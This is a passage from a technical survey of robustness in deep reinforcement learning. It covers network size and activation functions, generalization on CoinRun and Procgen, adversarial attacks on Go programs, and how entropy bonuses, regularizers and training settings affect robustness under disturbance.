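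The bound is also too loose to certify much. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, while the loss of discounted return can never exceed 200 times $R_{\max}$. For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, where $c$ is 1/4, the bound therefore improves on that limit only when $\tilde L\varepsilon$ is below about 0.04.

Pedley and colleagues pruned PPO policies during training on three simulated running and hopping tasks and tested them against several kinds of attack. Moderate pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25 percent while keeping at least 95 percent of the nominal return. This agrees with the navigation results, but the remaining weights continued to be trained during pruning, so the gain may not come from the smaller size.

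### Activation functions

Corsi and colleagues repeated their measurements with different activation functions and found no clear link between the function and the unsafe share. In Jumping World, the share ranged from 0.02 percent with Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, to 0.11 percent with tanh. In navigation, it ranged from 1.05 percent with tanh to 2.84 percent with Swish. Networks with sigmoid activations never reached the performance threshold.

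The advice they draw from this, to choose the activation function by reward alone, goes too far. No function is safer in general, since the ranking reversed between tasks, but the choice may well matter within a single task. In navigation, the difference between Tanh and Swish is larger than that between a 2 × 32 and a 4 × 256 network. In multi-agent training, Li and colleagues found a benefit from Leaky ReLU.

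A choice that helps training can also make a policy more fragile. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks whose first layer applies a sine to each weighted sum. Two earlier groups had found that such layers speed up learning. One attributed this to smooth features that ignore noise in the training targets, and the other to rapidly varying features that fit fine detail.

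A sine layer's features vary slowly with the input when its weights are small and rapidly when they are large. With a weight of 10, an input error of 0.3 moves the sine through almost half a cycle, which can take it from its highest value nearly to its lowest. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the weights grew to about the same scale during training, whether they started small or moderately large, and that the resulting features varied rapidly.

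They then added noise to the observations of trained SAC policies on eight simulated control tasks. At a medium noise level, policies trained with sine features performed about the same as or worse than those trained with ReLU. On a task with a running four-legged robot, the sine version scored higher than the ReLU version under low noise, but under medium noise it scored about 250 and the ReLU version about 400.

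Only the critic had the sine layer. All the policies had the same kind of actor, with ReLU activations, and a trained policy runs without its critic, so the critic's design must have affected robustness through training. Mavor-Parker and colleagues show that noise disturbs the critic's sine features far more than ReLU features, but they do not trace how this affects the actor. A likely explanation is that the actor learns from the critic's estimates, so a critic that varies sharply with the observation can train an actor that does the same.

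Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, undid part of the damage. Sine networks with weight decay roughly matched ReLU networks without it on six of the eight tasks. When both used weight decay, the ReLU networks did as well or better on all eight.

### Larger networks on unseen levels

The evidence so far favours small, smooth networks, but most of it concerns errors in the observations. By contrast, larger networks do better on unseen levels of the platform game CoinRun, and the same can hold across Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels.

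In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on new levels. They started from Impala, a common 15-layer image network that passes its final image features as a long list to a fully connected layer. At twice the standard width, that layer holds 73 percent of the network's 1.44 million parameters. Their version, Impoola, averages each feature over the whole image before this layer, which cuts the total to 0.41 million.

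Impala scored only slightly below Impoola on the easy training levels, but the difference was clearly larger on unseen levels. The largest Impoola network tested had 35 percent fewer parameters than Impala and scored 17 percent higher on unseen levels. Impoola also benefited from added width. It probably generalizes better because averaging makes the network less sensitive to where an object appears. The gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the player's character, so objects appear all over the screen. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) extends the comparison to sharper images and wider and deeper networks, again on unseen levels.

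These findings are compatible with the ones from navigation because the two kinds of test measure different things. Trumpp and colleagues average the return over levels that come from the same generator as the training levels. To do well there, a network has to recognize enemies and obstacles in new arrangements, which a network that is too small may never learn to do. Corsi and colleagues count every unsafe input, however rarely the robot encounters it, and they discard networks that perform badly in training. Their smallest network was already big enough for its task, so extra units could improve little. A larger network can therefore earn a higher average return on new levels and also have more inputs that an attacker could exploit, though neither group ran the other's test on its own networks.

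Parameter count is a poor summary of a network. Impoola did better with fewer parameters because of where it removed them, and the Sandwich policies were more robust than ordinary networks because of how their layers are combined.

### Recent large networks

Since 2025, several groups have found ways to train much larger networks than was previously practical in reinforcement learning, mostly by normalizing the signals inside the network. These networks are now strong candidates for robots, but the experiments mostly measure nominal return. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores its network, SimbaV2, by average return or success rate on four standard collections of tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, use the same kind of scoring for a network that learns from camera images. Its average score over 29 tasks was 0.549, and removing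 the normalization layers lowered it to 0.492. Neither score measures performance when the lighting changes or the camera moves.

Papers in this literature often use "robust" to describe training. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it for networks that learn well at many depths and widths. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines differences between training runs and finds that normalization reduces them or raises return for PPO, but does neither for SAC. Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Policy Iteration*, come closer to testing robustness after training, because they vary network width and also halve or double gravity and the masses in two balancing tasks. But they train new policies in each altered simulator, which tests whether an algorithm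 can learn there, not whether an existing policy still works.

Researchers often choose the type of network in the same way. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares a plain network, a graph network and a transformer as controllers for many humanoid robots. The graph network and the transformer had clearly better training curves, and the paper uses the transformer in all later experiments.

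Normalization keeps signals at a manageable size during training, but it does not guarantee a smooth policy, in which a small error causes only a small change in the output. Suppose a layer rescales its features to length 1. If the features are (0.01, 0), the output is (1, 0), but an error of -0.02 in the first feature changes the output to (-1, 0), amplifying the error a hundredfold. Whether these networks are more or less robust than older ones is an open question, and the tests in this section would take little compute to run on them.

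### Changing the type of network in Go

In research on the board game Go, the type of network was changed specifically to remove a weakness. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human on average. Yet earlier researchers had trained an opponent that beat it in 97 percent of games, even though amateurs can defeat that opponent. Several other Go programs had the same flaw, and all of them probably used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging positions that fails on larger patterns.

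Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained a 16-layer version entirely on games it played against itself. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

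The transformer still lost 78 percent of its games to an opponent that the researchers had adapted to it, even with 65,536 steps of search per move. The adapted opponent used the same general class of attack as before. When the transformer searched less, the original opponent, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games, although a player this weak should win none.

The experiment shows that the weakness doesn't depend on convolution, though Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other network would remove it. The figures of 97 and 78 percent don't show that the transformer was more robust, because the opponents and the amount of search differed.

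A Lipschitz bound would not obviously help either, because a Go program receives the exact board position, so there is no small input error to suppress. The shift comes from the opponent, whose play leads to positions that self-play rarely produces. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that trains only against copies of itself can learn to misjudge positions in ways that its training games never reveal.

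## Regularization, entropy bonuses and training noise

Agents that train on a fixed set of game levels can memorize those levels and fail on new ones. Regularization changes training to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalizing large weights. It has long been routine in supervised learning but was less common in deep reinforcement learning. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) suggest that this was because researchers usually trained and tested agents in the same environments, where regularization has no visible benefit.

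### Training and test levels in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game built to separate training from testing. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A single number determines each level, so researchers can generate as many levels as they want and test agents on new ones from the same generator.

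They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also on unlimited levels, with a new one in each episode. They repeated each experiment five times with different training sets. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with a three-layer network and by agents with Impala, the 15-layer network that Trumpp and colleagues later modified.

| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, new | Impala, training | Impala, new |
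|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the three-layer network, the training score is misleading because it is highest with 100 levels, which produce the worst agent on new levels. Training scores are nearly as poor a guide to the choice of network. With 500 levels, the two networks differ by 1.3 points in training but by almost 10 on new levels. With only 100 levels, the larger network has no advantage, so extra capacity helped only when the training levels were varied enough.

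Agents needed even more levels in other games. In a maze game, agents that trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 percent of them but only 68 percent of new ones, and the gap closed only when agents trained on around 128,000 mazes.

### Weight penalties, dropout and augmentation

Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels, kept the Impala network, and tried several regularizers:

- A weight penalty, also called L2 regularization or weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. A coefficient of 0.0001 worked best.
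- Dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero during training. The best rate was 10 percent.
- Batch normalization rescales each feature by its mean and variance in the current batch of examples. The output for one image then depends slightly on which other images are in the batch, which acts as noise.
- Data augmentation alters the images. Here it covered random rectangles with random colours.
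- Random actions replace the agent's choice with some probability at each step. A larger entropy bonus also makes actions more random, but through the policy itself.

The weight penalty and dropout both reduced the generalization gap, though dropout reduced it less. Augmentation and batch normalization raised the score on new levels. Combining the weight penalty, augmentation and batch normalization was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same weakness. Random actions and a larger entropy bonus each helped more than any of the other methods, by similar amounts. However, the agents using these two methods trained for 512 million steps, while those with a weight penalty trained for 256 million, so the comparison is not quite even. Neither method combined well with the other regularizers, and the researchers could not identify why.

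*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl et al., 2019) partly contradicted these results. It used the same game, code and network, again with 500 training levels, but tested only on new levels of the highest difficulty. Every agent had a weight penalty and augmentation, and some also had dropout or batch normalization. Both additions lowered the test score. Batch normalization lowered it most, although combining it with a weight penalty and augmentation had produced the best agent in the earlier study. Igl and colleagues suspect that batch normalization interacted with the weight penalty. The harder test levels may also have contributed, and the experiment used only three seeds.

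Regularizers also interact with training settings such as batch size. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (Song, Du and Jackson, 2019) compared the update directions computed on CoinRun's training and test levels. If the two agree, progress on the training levels also improves play on the test levels. Random actions brought the directions closer together, which coincided with higher test scores. But they also narrowed the range of batch sizes that worked, so an experimenter who tried them only at a batch size outside that range could conclude that they are harmful.

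### What an entropy bonus guarantees

The entropy bonus has the most developed theory of these methods. The objective is

$$J_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for one that chooses between two actions with equal probability. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. SAC adds the bonus to the reward, so its policy also learns to reach states where it can act randomly later. PPO usually adds an entropy term to the training loss for the states it has already visited, so the theory describes PPO less exactly.

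Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximizing this objective also maximizes the worst-case return over a particular set of altered rewards. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result with the coefficient and the size of the set written out. For a single decision among $A$ actions, let $\Delta(a)$ be the amount by which the reward of action $a$ falls. The set contains every change that satisfies

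$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\le e^{\varepsilon/\alpha}$$

and the worst case over the set is

$$\min_{\tilde r}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\alpha H(\pi)-\alpha\log A-\varepsilon$$

The last two terms are the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy also has the highest worst-case reward. The most harmful change lowers the reward for action $a$ by $\Delta(a)=\varepsilon+\alpha\log A+\alpha\log\pi(a)$, which is largest for the actions the policy chooses most often. A policy that spreads its choices more evenly therefore loses less reward.

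Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with two actions that have rewards of 2 and 1. With $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the set includes reducing both rewards by 0.5, or reducing one by 0.83 and leaving the other unchanged. One reward can fall by almost 1.19, but only if the other rises enormously.

| Probability of the better action | Expected reward, no change | Worst case in the set |
|---|---|---|
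| 1 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.73 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Maximizing the entropy objective gives the policy in the middle row, since $e^2/(e^2+e^1)=0.73$. The worst change for this policy lowers the first reward and raises the second until both are 1.12, so no other mix of actions would do better. The always-greedy policy earns more than the middle policy if the rewards don't change, but less in the worst case. The fair coin is worse than the middle policy in both columns, so more randomness is not always safer. With $\alpha=10$, maximizing the objective would give a policy close to the fair coin, taking the better action only 52 percent of the time.

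Raising the coefficient $\alpha$ can increase or reduce robustness, depending on how the set is defined. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.5 in the formula above, the set grows with $\alpha$. Near $\alpha=0$ no action may lose more than 0.5, while for very large $\alpha$ only the average loss has to stay below 0.5. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine analyse a version without the averaging over actions or the budget $\varepsilon$, in which a larger $\alpha$ shrinks the set.

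### From rewards to dynamics

People who build robots usually worry more about changes in the physics than in the reward, and the theorem can be extended to cover physics in three steps. Suppose the probabilities of the next state change from $p$ to $\tilde p$.

1. The return under $\tilde p$ equals the return under $p$ if each trajectory counts in proportion to how much more or less likely $\tilde p$ makes it.
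2. Taking logarithms turns this weight into a sum, with a term $\log\tilde p-\log p$ for each transition. The change in physics now has the form of a change in reward.
3. The reward theorem then applies, with the entropy of the action and the next state together. The part that belongs to the next state moves into the reward.

The logarithm acts on the original reward too, so the result holds for training on a different, pessimistic reward:

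$$\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t)+H[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps. With $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon$ again written out, the guarantee is

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right]\ge T\,e^{-\varepsilon}\exp\big(J_1(\pi;\,p,\bar r)\big)$$

Most users of SAC train on the task's own reward $r$ instead. If the next state is equally random everywhere, inverting the formula shows that their policy has a guarantee for the reward $e^{Tr}$, up to a constant factor. In a 100-step episode, a step whose task reward is 0.1 higher than another's then counts about 22,000 times as much. The guarantee therefore covers something very different from the return that is usually reported, and Eysenbach and Levine warn that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

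The theorem's assumptions exclude some common cases. Rewards must be positive, and the next state must be random with finite entropy, which rules out deterministic simulators. In an example with normally distributed noise, the theorem covers a constant push on the next state only if the noise also grows. If the noise stays the same, the push counts as infinitely large, so the theorem would not cover a steady wind. It also does not address errors in the observations.

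Ashlag and colleagues show that the result for dynamics cannot be made exact. Suppose that some bonus or penalty, depending only on the policy and the original dynamics, always equalled the loss from the worst change in dynamics. If every step gives the same reward, no change in dynamics affects the discounted return, so the bonus or penalty must be zero. Because it does not depend on the reward, it must also be zero for every other task, including those where a change in dynamics lowers the return. Lower bounds like the one above remain possible, but they may be loose.

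### Tests of larger entropy bonuses

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than these limits suggest. In one, a simulated arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers moved the puck sideways after 20 steps. Policies trained with different entropy coefficients all did well without the disturbance, so nominal performance alone gave no reason to prefer the one with the largest coefficient, but only that policy withstood large displacements.

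In another experiment, an arm inserted a peg into a hole, and a search found the most harmful position for the hole. With small displacements, the policies from standard training and entropy training both succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the entropy policy succeeded, and beyond 2 centimetres both failed. In tests that changed the body masses of simulated running and hopping robots, SAC with a large entropy coefficient did at least as well as two earlier robust RL algorithms, while a small coefficient was not enough.

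These gains are real, but they do not confirm the theorem. The pushing tests used the standard task, whose rewards are negative, so the guarantee does not apply. A separate test is closer to the theory but less informative. It scores policies on the worst-case reward $r-\log\pi$, which SAC maximizes in training when $\alpha=1$, so a good score is little evidence of how a policy would perform under new conditions.

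Eysenbach and Levine attribute the gains to the variety of solutions the policy learns. Their policy trained with an entropy bonus pushed the puck along many routes, some of which still worked when a new obstacle appeared. The policy from standard training nearly always hit the obstacle. In a navigation task, adding random noise to a trained policy also got the agent around a new obstacle, but it drove the agent into low-reward areas elsewhere. The entropy-trained policy had learned to act precisely near those areas and more randomly in open space.

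Ashlag and colleagues dispute how much variety an action-entropy bonus produces. In their manipulation task, it mostly added jitter around a single route, and a large obstacle on that route could make the policy fail. When they instead rewarded the entropy of the states the policy visits, its behaviour spread over separate routes and it often got past the obstacle. This is compatible with the earlier result if the obstacle there was small enough for jitter to find a way around it. The state-entropy bonus did not harm performance under smaller, more uniform changes, but its advantage shrank when there were few training episodes from which to estimate the visited states.

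All of this assumes that the policy keeps acting randomly after training, but developers often switch the randomness off and run the most probable action. For tasks with safety constraints, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that the most probable actions still tolerate action noise, because training pushes the most likely path away from the constraints. A plausible reason is that a robot at the edge of a drop, for example, has few safe actions left, so it can collect little entropy there.

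The theorem does not cover observation noise, which Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) study in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten PPO policies at each of five entropy settings to control chaotic systems, then added noise to the observations. Policies trained with an entropy bonus were more robust. The researchers relate this to measures of policy complexity, and one measure they examined is the product of layer norms, which bounds a network's Lipschitz constant. If that link holds, the bonus works partly by making the network smoother.

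However, their main measure divides the extra cost under noise by the cost without noise, so a poor policy can score well on it, as it can on the generalization gap. For example, a policy whose cost rises from 10 to 15 scores 50 percent, and one whose cost rises from 20 to 26 scores 30 percent, although the second policy is worse both with and without noise.

### Three remedies compared on a delivery task

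*Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) measures nominal performance and performance under shift over a wide range of coefficients. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid, picks up items and delivers them to a fixed location. Each delivery earns 15, each move costs 1, and uncollected items disappear after ten steps. The shift is in where items tend to appear. The agent trains on one pattern, and the researchers test it on that pattern and eleven others.

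They compare each agent with a greedy rule that heads for the most profitable item within reach. The best achievable gain over that rule is that of an SAC agent trained directly on the shifted pattern. If the greedy rule earned 100 and that agent 110, a score of 102 would be 20 percent of the achievable gain. Plain SAC reached about 20 percent. It was trained with an entropy bonus early on, which the researchers then set to zero because that gave the best nominal performance.

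| Change to plain SAC | Share of achievable gain under shift | Effect on nominal performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | |
| Entropy bonus kept on | up to 60% | Lower |
| Risk-averse objective | up to 53% | Higher |
| Some item locations randomized in training | about 60–80% | Higher with a little, lower with a lot |
| Stronger weight penalty | No improvement | Agent stops moving if the penalty is too strong |

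Keeping the entropy bonus on tripled the share. The theory gave reason to hope for this, and it at least applies to this kind of shift, which changes the probabilities of the next state. But performance under shift fell again when the coefficient became too large. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns which policy is best in the worst case for a given set, while Enders and colleagues measure an average over eleven particular patterns. A very random agent also loses reward on every unnecessary move under all eleven, much as the fair coin in the two-action example loses in both columns.

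The risk-averse version of SAC replaces the expected return $\mathbb{E}[R]$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R]$$

With a negative $\beta$, the objective penalizes variable returns. For $\beta=-0.1$, an even chance of a return of 0 or 20 is valued at 5.7, so a guaranteed return of 9 is better even though the gamble averages 10. Performance under shift peaked at $\beta=-2$ and collapsed when risk aversion was much stronger. Risk aversion also raised nominal performance. Enders and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work, that less variable returns make training converge to a better policy.

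The third remedy was to replace a share of the item locations in the training data with uniformly random ones. This worked best under shift once the share reached 40 percent, but the builder has to be able to alter the training environment and know which part to alter. Uniform locations are a natural choice when the locations may change. Randomizing the simulator's physics, which a later section covers, applies the same idea to dynamics.

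The choice between the first two remedies depends on how much nominal performance matters. Enders and colleagues averaged the two scores with different weights and found risk aversion better than the entropy bonus whenever nominal performance had a weight of at least 37 percent. Combining the two brought no further improvement. The difference between 53 and 60 percent is weak evidence, though, because they trained three seeds per setting and tested only the one with the best validation score. Given underspecification, another seed with a similar validation score might have handled the shift quite differently.

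The weight penalty failed in this test, although one helped on CoinRun and weight decay partly repaired Mavor-Parker and colleagues' sine networks. Plain SAC already had a penalty of 0.0001, the best value on CoinRun, so the test showed only whether a larger penalty would help. The kind of shift probably matters too. Smaller weights make an agent react less to small input errors, but an agent that has learned to wait near one corner has to behave differently when items start to appear in another.

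### Noise in the update and noise in the action

Dropout and random actions both add noise to training, but they add it at different points in the loop. In supervised learning, dropout affects only the update, because the training examples are already there. In reinforcement learning the same network also chooses the actions that produce the next examples. Igl and colleagues identify three ways in which this can do harm:

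- Noise in the acting policy can cause a bad move that ends the episode, so the agent never sees the rewards that come later.
- Noise in the critic makes the estimates of future return less reliable, and both the actor and the critic learn from those estimates.
- Noise can differ between the moment of acting and the moment of updating. This can trigger PPO's limit on changes in an action's probability, usually 20 percent. If dropout switches off different units at each moment, the probability of a good action might be 0.5 during play and 0.65 during the update. The ratio is then 1.3 before anything has been learned, and PPO ignores the step.

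Selective noise injection is meant to limit the harm that a regularizer's noise does to training. It turns the noise off while the agent plays and in the critic, and keeps it for part or all of the actor's update. With dropout on CoinRun, this reduced the harm, but dropout still did not improve performance. Selective noise injection worked better with an information bottleneck, and that combination had the highest score on new CoinRun levels. An information bottleneck is a regularizer that adds noise to the network's internal features and penalizes features that carry more information about the image than the task needs.

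The effect was larger in a grid world with a new random layout in every episode. Agents with the bottleneck and selective noise solved 43 percent of the two-room layouts and 21 percent of the three-room ones, while agents with other regularizers solved under 3 percent of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. In one-room layouts, suspending the noise slightly lowered performance, perhaps because the noise had helped the agent explore.

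Random actions were among the most helpful changes in the original CoinRun study, even though they too can end an episode early. One likely reason is that the random action replaces the agent's choice outside the network, so it adds no noise to the critic or to PPO's probability ratio. Random actions also give the agent practice in recovering from mistakes, which this report calls resilience. If 10 percent of actions are random, about 99.5 percent of 50-step episodes contain at least one.

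Noise in the executed action can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut worth 1.0 along ten steps of a cliff edge, or a safe detour worth 0.8. Without noise, training favours the shortcut. If each step along the edge carries a 5 percent chance of a random fall, the robot survives the shortcut 60 percent of the time, so the shortcut is worth 0.6 and training favours the detour. Dropout that acts only in the update leaves the shortcut worth 1.0, however much is added. After the noise stops, the robot that trained with it still takes the detour and earns 0.8 instead of 1.0, but it also stays away from the edge if a motor later starts to slip.

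## Learning rates, discounting and other training settings

The discount factor can also affect which route the robot learns to take past the cliff. Suppose the risk along the edge is still 5 percent per step, but the detour takes 30 steps instead of the shortcut's 10, and the goal is worth 1 either way. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.54 and the detour 0.74, so training favours the detour. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shortcut is worth 0.36 and the detour 0.21, so training favours the shortcut.

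Few developers choose a discount factor with robustness in mind. Chen and colleagues used 0.99 for nearly every algorithm and task in their benchmark, and researchers who vary it usually look at how well the agent trains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a trade-off between a low value, which makes an agent short-sighted, and a high value, which makes learning less stable. Researchers treat the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves a network's weights, in much the same way. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports a median rank correlation as high as 0.47 between the learning rate and nominal performance across 57 environments.

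Of three larger experiments, one uses teams of agents, one moves policies between two simulators, and one lets real robots continue learning after simulation.

### Fifteen settings in multi-agent training

Li and colleagues studied teams of agents that share a reward. They used MADDPG, which extends DDPG to several agents, and MAPPO and HAPPO, which extend PPO. Their 18 tasks came from four simulators:

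- six tasks for a pair of robotic hands, with episodes of about 80 steps
- six for groups of quadrotors, with about 1,600 steps
- three for traffic control, with about 1,000 steps
- three for voltage control in power grids, with about 200 steps

The researchers trained each algorithm with default settings and then with one of 15 settings changed at a time, using five seeds per version. They then froze the policies and tested them under 13 disturbances. Six affect observations through random noise, a step-by-step search for the most misleading error, or a trained attacker, with each method applied both weakly to all agents and more strongly to one. Six more apply the same methods to actions. The last changes the simulator's parameters, for which the researchers drew 50 sets of values and kept the worst result. They also measured resilience after each disturbance.

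Some simulator parameters, such as the penalty for a collision between quadrotors, are part of the reward, so this test does not purely measure robustness to new dynamics.

The paper reports 82,620 experiments, each of which is one evaluation of a trained model. This total is the product of 5 seeds, 18 tasks, 34 versions and 27 evaluations per model (one nominal, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience). The formula implies 3,060 trained models, but it has no factor for the three algorithms. The listed values give about 22 separately trained versions per algorithm, which would make about 6,000 models across the three algorithms. The work took around 230,000 GPU hours.

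### Mild and severe disturbances

Under mild disturbances, versions with a higher nominal score also tended to be more robust and more resilient. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Li and colleagues report that the weakening correlated with the severity of the disturbance at 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

Even the correlation between nominal score and score under mild disturbances may be less useful than it looks. Some of the tested versions probably trained badly, such as those with a learning rate ten times the default. A policy that has learned little scores poorly in every condition, and this alone produces a correlation. A builder usually has to choose among policies that have all learned the task, and for those the nominal score may be a much poorer guide to robustness.

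Robustness scores also correlated less between kinds of disturbance (changes to observations, actions or the simulator) than within a kind. Similarly, they correlated less between disturbances to all agents and disturbances to a single agent than within either group. Li and colleagues call these groups uncorrelated, but their tests show only that the correlations are lower. The test for the three kinds also probably counts each pair of disturbances twice, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Thirteen disturbances form 78 distinct pairs, but the test's statistics correspond to 156 values.

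MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. MADDPG adds noise to its actions throughout training, whereas the PPO-based policies become less random as they improve. This would explain MADDPG's advantage under disturbed actions, and it fits the benefit of random actions in CoinRun. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO under disturbed observations to their centralized critic, which uses information from the whole team during training. But the original MADDPG design also has a centralized critic, so something else must contribute.

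Two quadrotor tasks show that robustness and resilience don't always occur together. In one, the quadrotors drifted around their targets while an attacker disturbed their observations, but flew accurately to the targets once the attack ended. In the other, they reached a shared goal despite extra obstacles. But when the obstacles were removed and the quadrotors started close to that goal, one accelerated too fast and overshot, probably because they normally start farther away.

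### What each setting did

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting affected the results more than switching algorithms did. The table shows the effects of some changes, both alone and combined with others.

| Change from the default | Average effect alone | Weight for nominal score | Weight for robustness | Weight for resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005 | Better | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
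| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | Better | -0.97 | -0.09 | -0.16 |
| Advantage estimation (GAE) off | Better | -0.28 | -0.18 | -0.73 |
| Value normalization (PopArt) off | Better | 0.67 | 1.66 | 1.10 |
| Parameter sharing on | Worse | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.1 | Better | -1.10 | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 | Mixed | 2.88 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The weights come from a regression that uses the effects of the separate changes to predict the gain from each task's best combination of settings. A weight near 1 means a change's separate effect carried over to the combination. A negative weight means the combined gain was smaller where the separate effect was larger. The regression fits 27 weights to results from 18 tasks and three algorithms, so individual weights are uncertain. The signs still matter because all the weights for two of the paper's recommendations,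 Leaky ReLU and switching GAE off, are negative.

This is a general weakness of changing one setting at a time. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) points out that the effect of one setting depends on the others, and that the discount factor in particular interacts with the number of steps an agent collects before each update.

**Critic learning rate.** If the actor and critic learn at the same rate, the actor may follow errors that the critic has not yet corrected. A critic that learns faster can evaluate the current policy accurately before that policy changes much. This theory is well established, yet Li and colleagues note that most multi-agent code gives both networks the same rate. A faster critic is their best-supported recommendation, since it helped both alone and in combination with other changes. But the theory concerns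 stable training, so the gain in robustness may simply come from better-trained policies.

**Leaky ReLU.** A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and its incoming weights then receive no update. If the input stays negative throughout training, the unit is called "dead". Li and colleagues suggest that a disturbance can push a dead unit's input above zero, and the unit then adds an error to the network's output. Leaky ReLU outputs a small fraction of a negative input's value instead of zero, so the weights keep updating. The explanation is plausible, but they don't report how many units were dead or how many of those became active under disturbance.

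**Advantage estimation.** Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards. With $V(s)$ as the critic's estimate of future return, it computes

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is how much better one step turned out than the critic expected, and $\hat A_t$ is the credit for the action at time $t$. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 gives less weight to the $\delta$ values of distant steps, which makes the credit less noisy but more dependent on the critic.

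Suppose a reward of 10 arrives 50 steps after the action that earned it, and the critic predicts zero everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action gets a credit of 6.1 if $\lambda=1$, but only 0.47 if $\lambda=0.95$, the value used in these experiments. An accurate critic would remove most of this difference, because its estimates would rise as the reward came closer.

Li and colleagues suspect that sparse and variable rewards make such errors worse in their tasks. Their extra experiments with MAPPO fit this idea. In two multi-agent MuJoCo tasks, where several agents control the joints of one simulated body and rewards are frequent, switching GAE off lowered the return from 12,256 to 8,253 in one task and from 19,273 to 6,629 in the other. It made little difference in two simpler benchmarks. These are all nominal scores, so they don't measure GAE's effect on robustness.

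**Value normalization.** The returns a critic has to predict can grow greatly as an agent improves, so PopArt rescales them during training to keep them at a similar size. Switching PopArt off helped on average in the 18 tasks, but it lowered the nominal return to 8,716 and 8,876 in the same MuJoCo tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that PopArt is unnecessary when rewards already have a stable scale, which would explain why it brings no benefit but not why it does harm.

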